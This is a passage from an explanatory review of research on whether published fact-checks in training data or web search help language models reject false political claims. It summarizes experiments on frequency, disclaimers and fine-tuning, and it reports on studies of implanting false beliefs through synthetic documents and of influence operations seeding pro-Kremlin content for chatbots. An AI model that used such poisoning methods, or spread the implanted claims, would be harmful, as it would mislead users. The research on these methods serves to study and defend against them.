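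The threshold is a length of time, so the value of thirty fact-checks depends on how much other text lies between them. The OLMo training run that Liu and colleagues examined had reached 400,000 steps. Thirty articles spread evenly over a run of that length would appear about once every 13,000 steps, compared with once every 100 steps in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

On this account, one fact-check would have very little effect left by the end of training unless it appeared late, and even thirty might be too few by themselves. Accuracy would then stay flat over the lowest rebuttal counts and start to rise only once rebuttals appeared often enough. This pattern differs from both a jump at the first rebuttal and a gradual rise that starts immediately.

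There are two reasons not to apply the threshold too strictly. A claim with thirty fact-checks has usually also appeared in many news stories, and any story that states the facts needed to settle the claim would count as another encounter. Larger models also gain more from each encounter, as Chang and colleagues found when they compared OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the study by Kandpal and colleagues, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest on questions with the most documents. A much larger model may therefore learn from encounters that are too far apart for a seven-billion-parameter model.

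When Chang and colleagues repeated a passage word for word, the model improved more at each encounter but tended to forget faster than when they reworded it each time. By the end of the experiment, the two methods had produced similar gains. These results give no strong reason to count thirty separately written fact-checks very differently from one article reprinted on thirty sites, as long as all the copies stay in the training data.

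### Rebuttals repeat the false claim

All of these experiments counted or inserted text that states a fact. O'Rourke's fact-check for PolitiFact mentions Obama's birth and Kenya together, so a count of texts that name both Obama and Kenya would group it with posts that spread the rumour and with accurate accounts of his Kenyan father. A claim with thirty rebuttals may also have hundreds or hundreds of thousands of uncorrected copies on the web, and fact-check archives don't record how many.

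In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied the effect of conflicting claims in training text. They paired each of 52 simple facts with one plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When 10% of the training statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and exceeded 55% when at least 90% were.

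The true answer held up well against an equal amount of false text, probably because the models had learned it in their original training. Surprisingly, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones. The shifts came abruptly, after long periods with no apparent change. If rebuttals work similarly, average accuracy over many claims could rise smoothly while the model's answer on any single claim flips at a particular point.

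Falsehoods that always take the same form may be particularly hard to outweigh. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses arithmetic to explain why. If half the documents on a question give the right answer and the other half are split equally among *N* different wrong ones, a model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/*N*. With five wrong answers, the right one is five times as likely as each of the others, even though the model does not distinguish true answers from false ones. Rumours about Obama's birthplace nearly always name Kenya, so *N* is close to 1 and the right answer has little advantage.

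Fact-checks may have an advantage because of their style. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models learn faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and favour its version of the facts when sources conflict. The preference was stronger in larger models. A carefully edited fact-check might therefore outweigh several hasty social media posts, but it would not have this advantage over a false claim in a polished article or a politician's press release.

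In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether a model finds a falsehood more acceptable just because people say it often. They took false statements about climate change that a model had correctly called false, rewrote each one in six uncertain forms, such as "It is believed that...", and asked the model for a new verdict. They also asked it, in a separate question, to estimate on a scale from 1 to 100 how often people make statements of that type.

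The models changed their verdict from "false" on about a quarter of the rewritten statements, and were more likely to do so for statements they had rated as more frequent. For GPT-4o, each extra point on the frequency scale raised the odds of a "not false" answer by about 7%, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. The effect was smaller for the other two models, at about 5% for DeepSeek-v2 and 2.5% for LLaMA3.

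The frequencies in this study are the models' own estimates, and nobody compared them with training text. The rewording could also explain part of the result. "It is believed that the climate isn't changing" may be accurate, since some people do believe it, and a model might rate such a statement as common. Models stopped judging statements false about half the time when they were worded this way, far more often than with the other forms. The researchers call the work exploratory, and it is weak evidence that repeating falsehoods in training makes models more likely to accept them.

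Repetition within a prompt also gives mixed results. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated claims in a simulated news feed and asked four models to rate them. Repetition specifically raised Gemma-3-4b-it's ratings of truth, while GPT-5-nano showed no such effect and mild scepticism towards repeated content. Since models respond so differently to repetition in a prompt, repetition in training seems unlikely to affect them all in the same way.

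### Training on denials and warnings

A few experiments have trained models on falsehoods that carry some kind of denial. In *Believe It or Not*, the largest of those described here, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with a 70-billion-parameter model. For each false fact, they generated about 40,000 documents that treated it as true. One set described a world where people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it usually kept to such implanted facts when another model argued against them.

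The researchers also tried adding disclaimers to the false documents. The model still adopted the false facts, except when they were egregious, such as a wrong law of gravity. Making the sources look more or less credible had little effect. Most false political claims are less obviously wrong, like an incorrect oven temperature, so these results suggest that a warning label on a false post may not cancel its effect on a model.

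Unlike a false document with a disclaimer, a fact-check rebuts the claim throughout and supplies the correct facts. An article stating that Obama was born in Honolulu teaches a model the true answer even if the model learns nothing from the word "false". This may be the main way fact-checks help. If so, a fact-check that reports only a lack of evidence, without a correct fact to replace the claim, would teach much less.

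In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on insecure code that was either presented as normal or marked with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model produced insecure code 16.7% of the time before this training, 83.3% after training on the unmarked examples, and 76.7% after training on the marked ones. Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection.

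The experiment is small. All the percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably rests on about 30 outputs, and a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is also less worrying for fact-checking because every output from the model trained on marked examples also reproduced the warning. If a model learns a false claim and its denial together, it will tend to produce the denial when someone asks whether the claim is true, which would be a correct verdict and an example of a memorized debunking.

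Models can learn to use labels under the right conditions. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers trained a model on statements with one of two tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the answers to questions elsewhere in the training data, and those with the second contradicted them. The researchers then added new tagged statements to test whether the model would treat the two kinds differently. They suggest that the tags came to work like "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false". Real training data might teach a model something similar about PolitiFact ratings, since a claim that PolitiFact rates False usually conflicts with what reliable sources report. This extension is plausible, but the experiment used artificial tags and a model of only 2.8 billion parameters.

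Direct questions can also miss part of what a model has learned from false text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on Facebook posts with a misleading claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some of the models no longer gave the inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. In another task, about capital cities, a model could answer correctly when asked directly but still lean towards the false answer in a game. A model might therefore correctly reject a heavily rebutted claim and still write a summary that relies on part of it. Nearly all tests of fact-checking measure verdict accuracy, which would not reveal this problem.

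### Fine-tuning on labelled falsehoods

Developers can also teach corrections deliberately through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,611 false claims on politics, health and science from fact-checking sources, including Snopes. They paired each claim with a statement that it is false and a correction based on the fact-check, then mixed these pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the corrections made up 5% of the total.

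They then tested four models, with between 3.8 billion and eight billion parameters, on 200 false claims that were not in the training set. On average, the models rejected 45.8% of these claims before the fine-tuning and 76.0% afterwards. For one of the models, Mistral-7B, the researchers also varied the share of corrections:

| Share of corrections | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
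| 2% | 64.5% |
| 5% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 83.5% |
| 20% | 85.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few percent. This is the closest these experiments come to plotting accuracy against fact-check exposure, but it reflects the total amount of correction in the fine-tuning data, not how often any one claim was corrected.

The researchers held the test claims out of this fine-tuning, so the gain can't come from memorizing corrections of those claims during it. The models may have learned to recognize signs of misinformation, as Raza and colleagues argue, or they may just have become more likely to say "false". Every claim in the rejection test was false, so its results fit both explanations. Accuracy also rose by 12.4 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions. This is some evidence of real improvement, but TruthfulQA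 doesn't measure how often the models reject true political claims. The researchers leave the risk of excessive refusals for future work.

Transfer between subjects was weaker. After fine-tuning on health claims alone, the rejection rate was 84.2% for health, 68.5% for science and 61.8% for politics. Political falsehoods often depend on what someone said, spent or voted for, so general signs of misinformation help less in detecting them. A false claim about a state's road budget, for example, can be phrased like any ordinary sentence in a speech.

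If ordinary training text has a similar effect, many fact-checks could make a model more likely to reject any doubtful claim, even one without a rebuttal. Accuracy would then rise on both checked and unchecked false claims, so comparing the two groups would understate how much the model had gained from fact-checks.

### From archive counts to training text

A claim's rebuttal count may be much higher or much lower than the number of rebuttals in a model's training data. Some publishers block AI companies' crawlers, apparently including about 15% of the organizations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey. Developers also filter what they collect, and a filter against offensive language could remove a fact-check because it quotes a hateful rumour. They usually remove duplicates too, so only one of twenty reprints of an article may remain.

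Copies of a fact-check on other sites increase a model's exposure to it. A newspaper may report PolitiFact's verdict, a Wikipedia editor may cite it, and forum users may paste it into an argument. The verdict can reach the training data through these copies even if the original site blocks crawlers. Some developers also train their models on the same text several times, as Gottesman and colleagues did in some of their training runs. The false claim about Governor Lane's hospitals, which had two independent fact-checks before the cutoff, might therefore correspond to no training documents or to dozens.

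When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for rebuttals directly. Liu and colleagues searched Dolma, the collection used to train OLMo, with WIMBD, a tool that counts the documents containing given words. A researcher could use the same tool to look for distinctive sentences from each fact-check in the archive, and then for other documents that mention the people and places in the claim. The researcher would have to read a sample of the results, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and sort them into documents that deny the claim, assert it or only mention its subject. This would give an estimate of how many documents rebut the claim and how many repeat it uncorrected.

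Such searches make many mistakes. A search for exact words misses a document that calls Governor Lane "the governor". Adding alternative names brings in unrelated material, and Gottesman and colleagues found that as few as 27% of the results from this kind of search were relevant. Their own method, which searches for labelled people and things instead of words, kept that figure above 97%. However, it covers only their Wikipedia collection, and political claims often lack a second name to search for. "Dante" and "Florence" identify a fact fairly well, but "Lane" and "hospitals" would match every article about the governor's health policy.

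The companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't publish their training data. An open collection may be a reasonable substitute in some cases. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections and found that the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Fact-checks may vary more between collections, because a single publisher can remove thousands of them by blocking crawlers. Researchers can also look for indirect signs of exposure, such as answers that echo the wording of published corrections. Otherwise, researchers testing a commercial chatbot have to use the archive count, which measures exposure with a large and unknown error. Such errors usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so finding no relationship would not rule out an effect of rebuttals in training.

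## Accuracy on claims with and without a published fact-check

The most direct test of the hypothesis so far is a 2026 preprint, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*. It examines 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabricated stories spread by eight documented, state-sponsored influence operations. It compares responses to stories that at least one fact-checker certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked with responses to stories that none had.

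Overall, the models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. These results are similar to those in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), in which chatbots debunked about three-quarters of recent state falsehoods.

The models rejected stories with a certified fact-check 93% of the time and stories without one 76% of the time. They failed to reject those without a fact-check more than three times as often as those with one (24% against 7%).

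The preprint's abstract leaves out the names of the models, the wording of the questions and how the researchers looked for fact-checks. It also doesn't specify whether the models could search the web, so the correct answers may not come from training alone.

### Working back from the averages

The abstract gives no number of stories for each group, but simple arithmetic produces an estimate. The total of 2,268 responses is exactly 36 times 63, so each story probably drew 36 responses, nine from each model. If so, the overall rejection rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by the number of stories in each. With *k* as the number of checked stories:

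93*k* + 76(63 − *k*) = 81 × 63

*k* = 63 × (81 − 76) / (93 − 76) ≈ 18.5

The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the number of checked stories, *k*, could be anywhere from 16 to 22. The comparison is probably between 18 or 19 checked stories, with about 670 responses, and 44 or 45 unchecked stories, with about 1,600 responses.

At least 13 points of the 17-point gap come from models giving unclear answers more often about unchecked stories. Only about 68 responses repeated a fabrication. Even if all of them concerned unchecked stories, they would make up about 4% of the responses in that group, and unclear answers would account for the other 20 points of its 24% failure rate. Unclear answers on checked stories can't have exceeded that group's total failure rate of 7%. This fits the researchers' view that a fact-check can move a model from hedging to outright rejection.

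An unclear answer is sometimes appropriate. Suppose an influence operation invents a story about a minister's secret villa a month after a model's training data ends. If the model can't search the web, "I can't confirm this" is a reasonable reply, and a flat rejection would be partly a guess. Readers might still be better off with the rejection, but a test that counts only outright rejections as successes will make a suitably cautious model look worse.

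### Why the number of stories limits the certainty

The 36 responses about one story are not independent. A model that has learned that the story is false will probably reject it all nine times, and the other models will often do the same because they have probably trained on much of the same web text.

In a smaller study, one chatbot's responses clustered strongly by question. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots, asking each chatbot each question eight times. Microsoft's Copilot linked to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 28 of its 104 answers. All 28 answers were to four of the questions, and on three of those Copilot linked to the network every time.

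The usual correction for clustered data uses the correlation between two responses about the same story, written *ρ*. It is 0 if the responses are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With 36 responses per story, the effective number of responses is 2,268 / (1 + 35*ρ*). The table applies this to the estimated sizes of the two groups:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Effective number of responses | Approximate 95% margin on the 17-point gap |
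|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,268 | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 504 | ±6 points |
| 0.3 | 197 | ±10 points |
| 0.5 | 123 | ±12 points |
| 1 | 63 | ±17 points |

If all 36 responses to a story always agreed, the data would amount to 63 observations, and the margin would be as large as the gap. The real correlation is probably somewhere in the middle of the table. If so, the groups likely differ, but the difference could easily be 8 points or 25.

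The 93% average also comes from so few checked stories that adding one the models never rejected would lower it by about five points. The stories come from only eight operations. If fact-checkers concentrated on an operation whose stories were easy to recognize as false, part of the gap would reflect that operation's methods.

### What models may have read about the unchecked stories

The 76% may reflect published reporting as well as judgment. No certified fact-checker had debunked those stories, but somebody had investigated all eight operations and published the results. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, published one such account of Storm-1516, a Russian network that makes up stories for Western audiences. Reports like this often describe individual stories and show that they are false.

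Some of the correct answers on unchecked stories may therefore also come from memorized debunkings. If so, the study compared stories that had a certified fact-check with stories that had fewer or different public rebuttals. The gap between rebutted stories and stories that nobody had rebutted could be wider than 17 points.

Other differences between the groups, such as fame, could have widened the measured gap. Fact-checkers may prefer stories they can disprove conclusively, and many of those would also be easier for a model to reject.

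All 63 stories were fabricated, so a model's tendency to reject every lurid report about a politician could inflate its accuracy on stories both with and without a published fact-check. This tendency would create a gap between the two accuracy rates only if the fact-checked stories sounded more lurid than the others.

### Echoes of published corrections

In exploratory analyses, the researchers also found that models repeated the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during training. They suggest that fact-checks therefore affect the models through training data.

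Short of searching the training data, distinctive details are about the best evidence that a model was exposed to a rebuttal. Suppose a fact-check exposes a forged contract by pointing out that the notary's stamp misspells a town's name. If models trained after the fact-check mention the misspelling and models trained before it never do, the later models very likely learned from the fact-check or from something that copied it. This still wouldn't prove that the fact-check made the difference, because the models might have rejected the contract anyway.

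Ordinary words would be much weaker evidence. "Fabricated" and "no evidence" appear in thousands of debunkings, and the names of people and places come from the false story itself. The fact-checker may also have quoted a phrase from an earlier police statement or newspaper report. If the models could search the web, they could have taken the vocabulary from a page they had just found.

Timing doesn't remove all of these problems. Models with later training data are usually newer and better, so they may give more detailed explanations that share more words with a fact-check. A stricter test would compare each response with the correction of that story and with corrections of other stories from the same operation. If models learned from the fact-checks, a response should resemble the correction of its own story more closely, and only when that correction appeared early enough for the model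 to have trained on it. The shared wording is only a promising clue without knowing how the researchers chose the vocabulary and how many ways of choosing it they tried.

### Whether one fact-check is enough

The researchers conclude that even a single published fact-check can make a model reject a story outright. The comparison between 93% and 76% can't establish this, because the checked group includes every story with at least one fact-check, and some may have had ten.

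Here is an invented example. Suppose there were 18 checked stories, of which four had one fact-check, six had three and eight had ten. Three very different patterns would produce the same average:

| Pattern | No fact-check | One | Three | Ten | Average for checked stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the first fact-check | 76% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Gradual rise | 76% | 82% | 92% | 99% | 93% |
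| No effect until the third | 76% | 76% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

No effect at all also remains possible.

Knowing how many fact-checks each of the 18 stories had could narrow this down. If 12 had exactly one, the models must have rejected those 12 at least 89.5% of the time on average, even if they always rejected the other six. Rejection would then clearly be more common for stories with one fact-check than for stories with none, whatever the cause. If only four had exactly one, the models could have rejected those four as rarely as 68.5% of the time, which is below the rate for unchecked stories. Most claims in fact-check archives have only one fact-check under strict matching, which favours the researchers' interpretation, but stories from international influence operations may attract more.

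Training experiments also give some reason to doubt that one fact-check is enough. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of a single passage fades as a model trains on other text. But copies and news reports can repeat a fact-check, so one fact-check in the archive could be enough even if a single training document is not.

A cleaner approach is to ask a model about the same claim before and after its first fact-check. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began asking several models about claims just before it published its articles on them, and again afterwards. Over five months it listed 33 errors from before publication and six from after, five of which repeated earlier ones. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window gave a corrected answer after publication, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth supposedly from the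 Artemis II moon mission.

This design removes differences between claims, but the models are very unlikely to have learned the new articles through training within days, so any effect must have come through web search. Some answers may also have changed by chance or because other reports appeared, and Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it left unchecked. Many of the errors concerned images and videos, and Google objected that the test used outdated Gemini models. The results show that one fact-check is sometimes, but not always, followed by a correction.

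### Claims that are widely debunked and claims too obscure to debunk

Alyukov and colleagues also deliberately varied fact-check coverage. Three of their 13 questions concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five used details from Pravda stories that were "too niche to have been publicly debunked". The other five came from a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The researchers asked the questions in April 2025 and let the chatbots decide whether to search the web.

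Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The researchers don't break these down by type of question, so the study can't show whether accuracy was lower on the obscure claims. They do break down the links to Pravda sites:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
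| Claims too obscure to have been debunked | 160 | 20 (13%) |

One pair of questions is especially useful because it differs only in the country named. Copilot never linked to a Pravda site when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a widely debunked claim, but it did so all eight times when asked the same about Armenia.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up poor ones. This is plausible, but the obscure questions closely followed Pravda's stories, so a search engine would naturally return the matching pages. An answer can also link to Pravda without endorsing it, and only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim.

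The researchers' estimate implies that the obscure questions multiplied the odds of a Pravda link by about 30, with a 95% range from roughly 2 to 500. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the 416 answers as separate observations when they come from only 13 questions.

American Sunlight Project's *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* describes a similar contrast. OpenAI's GPT-4o firmly rejected the claim that the massacre in Bucha was staged, but for the less widely discussed missile strikes on Sumy it cited a Pravda article, which was about an earlier attack on the city. This evidence is anecdotal, and the two cases differed in the model's use of search as well as in the amount of coverage.

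### The missing study of fact-check numbers

No study appears to relate a model's accuracy to the number of fact-checks a claim has received, although a small or very recent one may exist. Several studies come close. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) relates models' errors to features of the claims, but those features don't seem to include the number of fact-checks. It finds more errors on factual statements and in underrepresented languages. Van de Sande and colleagues studied frequencies, but these were only the models' own estimates.

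In the study with the closest design, *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined 12 disputed or debunked medical associations, such as the one between vaccines and autism. They asked models directly whether there was evidence for each claim, and also asked questions that assumed it was true, such as "How does X cause Y?" They then investigated how often documents in open training collections supported or refuted each claim. A non-negligible share supported the disputed claims, and models could then repeat them.

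This approach has an advantage over counting fact-checks in an archive because it measures what a model could have read both for and against a claim. But 12 claims are too few to show whether accuracy jumps at the first rebuttal or rises steadily, especially since the claims also differ in fame and plausibility.

Jia and colleagues' work on medical abbreviations shows how to make such counts more reliable. They counted the documents that contained both an abbreviation and its full form, had GPT-4o judge how many in a sample of up to 500 used the abbreviation in the right sense, and scaled up the result. For example, if 5,000 documents contained both terms and 400 of a sample of 500 were relevant, the estimate would be 4,000. Models did better on abbreviations that appeared more often. The same procedure could save researchers much of the reading needed to count rebuttals of political claims.

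### From state-made stories to domestic politics

A fact-check may matter more for an invented story than for an ordinary political claim. One of the NewsGuard questions Alyukov and colleagues used was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had spent 14.2 million euros of military aid on a retreat that Hitler used to visit. A model might rate this as implausible, but ordinary documents rarely record that a purchase never happened, so a rebuttal may be the only text that directly contradicts the story. By contrast, a model could reject the claims about Obama's birthplace and the road budget using ordinary published facts.

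Government-made stories can also reach a model in far greater numbers than local political claims. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A state legislator's remark about road spending may not appear there.

A model is usually right to reject a fabrication, but domestic claims are often partly true. A politician may cite a real spending figure but choose a misleading year for comparison, and a model that calls the whole claim false would wrongly reject the figure too. Local claims may be harder still. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that models assessed claims from national news better than claims from local news, and suggests that training data may represent national stories better. The models also judged true claims more accurately than false ones, which is another reason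 not to generalize from a test made up entirely of fabrications.

Still, some state-made stories end up in domestic politics. According to Meduza, US Vice President JD Vance repeated a story from Storm-1516. Another of the NewsGuard questions, about whether a Ukrainian defence official had stolen $46 million, has the same form as corruption allegations in many election campaigns. The preprint's results are most relevant to invented scandals like these, and much less relevant to statistical claims such as the one about the road budget, where the model has to find or recall the right figures.

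## Claims fact-checked after a model's training data ends

Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so checked and unchecked claims also differ in whether they seemed worth the effort. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only claims that have a fact-check and sorting them by when they were first checked. A model can't have memorized a fact-check published after its training data ended. If many of a model's correct verdicts come from memorized debunkings, it should do worse on claims first checked after that cutoff.

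### What a fall in accuracy could mean

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2024. The model gives the right verdict on 80% of the claims that fact-checkers examined in the first half of that year, but on only 65% of those from the second half. Its training data lacks the fact-checks from those later months, but it also lacks the speeches, votes, budgets and news reports that many of the later claims are about. Either gap could explain the drop in accuracy, which could be just as large if the model had never learned anything from a fact-check.

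Measuring accuracy separately on true and false claims helps a little in distinguishing the effect of missing news from that of missing rebuttals. Missing news should lower a model's accuracy on both kinds of claim, while missing rebuttals should mainly lower it on false ones. However, a model that tends to answer "false" when it doesn't recognize a claim may stay accurate on false claims after the cutoff, even if it used to rely on memorized rebuttals, and become less accurate only on true ones.

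Training data also doesn't end sharply on a single date. People keep writing about an event for months, so the data usually covers events from the last few weeks before the cutoff less thoroughly than events from the year before. Developers may add newer text in later rounds of training, and some don't publish a cutoff. A gradual decline is therefore more likely than a sudden drop, and it is harder to distinguish from other changes over the same period.

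### Early tests and the changing mix of verdicts

In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models whose training data ended in September 2021. They used 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022, 500 for each of the six ratings, and told the models who had made each claim and when. They tested the models both from memory and with access to Google search, filtering PolitiFact out of the search results.

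Accuracy rose over the years, even when the models worked from memory, and did not drop suddenly after September 2021 in either condition. Quelle and Bovet suggest that OpenAI's later training on human feedback may have given the models some information about newer events.

A change in the mix of PolitiFact's verdicts is at least as plausible an explanation. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) looked at the statements PolitiFact rated after June 2021, which it treats as the end of ChatGPT's training data. PolitiFact rated 54.27% of them False and 17.68% Pants on Fire, a very different mix from before. It had begun to check more suspicious social media posts, most of which turned out to be false.

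This matters because the models were much more accurate on some ratings than others. With the six ratings collapsed into true and false, GPT-3.5, working from memory, correctly classified 92% of the Pants on Fire claims and 82% of the False ones, but only 36% of the Half True ones. Its accuracy would be about 64% if all six ratings were equally common, and about 75% with the later mix if the remaining claims were spread evenly over the other four ratings. The same change would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 83%. Both increases would come from the mix of ratings alone, without either model learning anything new. Quelle and Bovet balanced the ratings over the whole period but not within each year, so their later claims were probably also more often false.

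Their test would also have had trouble detecting a drop, because at most 15 months of the claims fall after the cutoff and the main line on their chart is a yearly rolling average, which would spread a sudden change over a year.

Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, tested models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. Most of these models finished training before 2024. They had lower F1 scores on true claims from 2024 than on earlier true claims, but higher scores on false claims from 2024 than on earlier false claims. If the models had relied heavily on memorized debunkings, their scores on false claims would more likely have fallen.

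However, the mix of verdicts could have produced this result too. For each year from 2013 to 2023, Fontana and colleagues used 25 true and 25 false claims. For 2024, they found only 30 true claims and combined them with 470 false ones. Here is what happens to an imaginary model that is right about 80% of both kinds of claim in both periods:

| | One earlier year | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims right | 20 of 25 | 24 of 30 |
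| False claims right | 20 of 25 | 376 of 470 |
| F1, "true" | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| F1, "false" | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In 2024, the model wrongly labels 94 false claims as true, far more than the 24 true claims it labels correctly. Its F1 score on true claims falls sharply and its F1 score on false claims improves, although its ability hasn't changed. Comparing the models' accuracy between periods, separately for true and false claims, would have avoided this problem.

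### Larger tests with a steadier mix

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) kept the mix of claims much closer in *Scaling Truth*. They tested nine models without web search on 5,000 claims from 174 fact-checking organizations in 47 languages. Those claims end in June 2023, so for the date test they collected 1,056 true and 1,056 false claims from after November 2023, later than every model's cutoff. They compared these with 2,424 claims from before September 2021. Leaving out the two years in between avoids most of the uncertainty about when each model's training data ended.

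The models could answer "true", "false" or "other", and the researchers scored them in three ways. Suppose a model gives a definite verdict on 40 of 100 claims and is right about 34 of those:

- Its certainty rate is 40%, the share of claims on which it commits itself.
- Its selective accuracy is 85%, because 34 of its 40 definite verdicts are right.
- Its abstention-friendly accuracy is 94%, because this measure counts the 60 "other" answers as successes too.

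Selective accuracy was lower on the later claims. The smaller models also gave fewer definite verdicts on these claims, which improved their abstention-friendly accuracy. The larger models did worse on both accuracy measures. Qazi and colleagues nonetheless describe performance on the two sets as generally comparable. They suggest that small models may become more confident about familiar claims without being able to judge them correctly.

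About 57% of the earlier claims were false, compared with half of the later ones, so a model that always answered "false" would have been seven points less accurate on the later claims. This difference could largely explain a modest fall in selective accuracy.

Accuracy on claims made after a model's cutoff can differ greatly between studies of the same model. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on more than 80% of the claims from after its cutoff. The cutoff alone can't explain this gap of over 30 points, because both sets of claims came after it. Much of the gap probably comes from how hard the claims were or how the researchers asked about them. Harder claims could also account for part of the drop within *RealFactBench*.

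In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built a test set that avoids some of these problems. They collect new claims from ClaimReview records every quarter and plan to continue until at least the end of 2028. Only about 0.3% of the records contained a claim that was acceptable as it stood, so they had language models write corrected versions of misleading claims to balance accurate and misleading claims in every period. If a legislator falsely said that the road budget fell by a fifth, the corrected version might say that it grew slightly.

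Rothermel and colleagues report that models perform worse on claims from after their training cutoffs. Because the set is balanced, this is better evidence of a real decline than a comparison in which the mix of verdicts also changes. But a machine generated the corrected claims from the fact-checks, and they may be easier or harder to judge than true claims that people made. The researchers did remove nearly a quarter of the corrected claims for being too specific or unlike something people would share.

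With a regularly updated set like this, researchers can also use a better design and give the same claims to two models with different cutoffs. GPT-4o-Mini's training data ends in October 2023 and GPT-5.2's in August 2025, so only GPT-5.2 could have learned fact-checks from 2024. Suppose GPT-5.2 scores 14 points higher than the older model on claims from 2024, but only six points higher on claims from late 2025, which are too recent for either. The six points would reflect its greater general ability, and the other eight would probably reflect what it learned from text written between the two cutoffs. Changes in the claims over time are much less of a problem because both models get the same claims. The eight points would still include the benefit of ordinary news as well as rebuttals.

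### Measuring what a model already knows

Dates are a crude guide to what a model has learned about a claim. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tried to measure this for individual claims. They asked a model to write a fact-checking article about each claim and collected the article that human fact-checkers had published. They then used GPT-4o-Mini to extract the statements of evidence from both. If the model's article contained most of the evidence in the human one, the model had presumably learned it in training.

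To score the overlap, a program pairs each piece of evidence in the human article with at most one piece in the model's article. It chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, then divides that total by the number of pieces in the human article:

*s* = (1 / *n*) × max Σ *f*(*m*, *h*)

Here *n* is the number of pieces of evidence in the human article, and *f*(*m*, *h*) is the similarity between a piece *m* from the model's article and a piece *h* from the human article. The sum covers all the pairs, and "max" means the program uses the pairing with the largest sum. Because the formula divides the sum by *n*, padding the model's article does not raise the score, and every human piece without a partner lowers it.

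Here is an invented example for the false claim that a state cut its road budget by a fifth. The numbers are similarities.

| | Model: "The state spent $500 million on roads in 2024" | Model: "It spent $400 million in 2025" |
|---|---|---|
| Human: "The state spent $500 million on roads in 2024" | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Human: "It spent $510 million in 2025" | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Human: "The transport department confirmed both figures" | 0.40 | 0.42 |

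The best pairing matches the two statements about 2024 with each other and the two about 2025 with each other. The human article's last statement has no partner, so the score is (1.00 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.64. One more unpaired statement in the human article would have lowered the score to 0.48.

The example also shows a weakness of the score, which measures how similar the articles are but not whether the model's evidence is correct. The model's figure for 2025 is invented and would confirm the false claim, yet the score is high because the two statements differ only in a number.

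He and colleagues calculated the score with three measures of similarity. One, METEOR, compares wording, and they used the threshold of 0.25 that earlier researchers had set. The other two compare sentence vectors, and for these they chose a threshold of 0.6 because it agreed best with human judgments on a sample of 180 claims. At that threshold, one vector measure agreed with the human labels 75.6% of the time and the other 82.2%. For their main results, they flagged a claim only if it reached all three thresholds.

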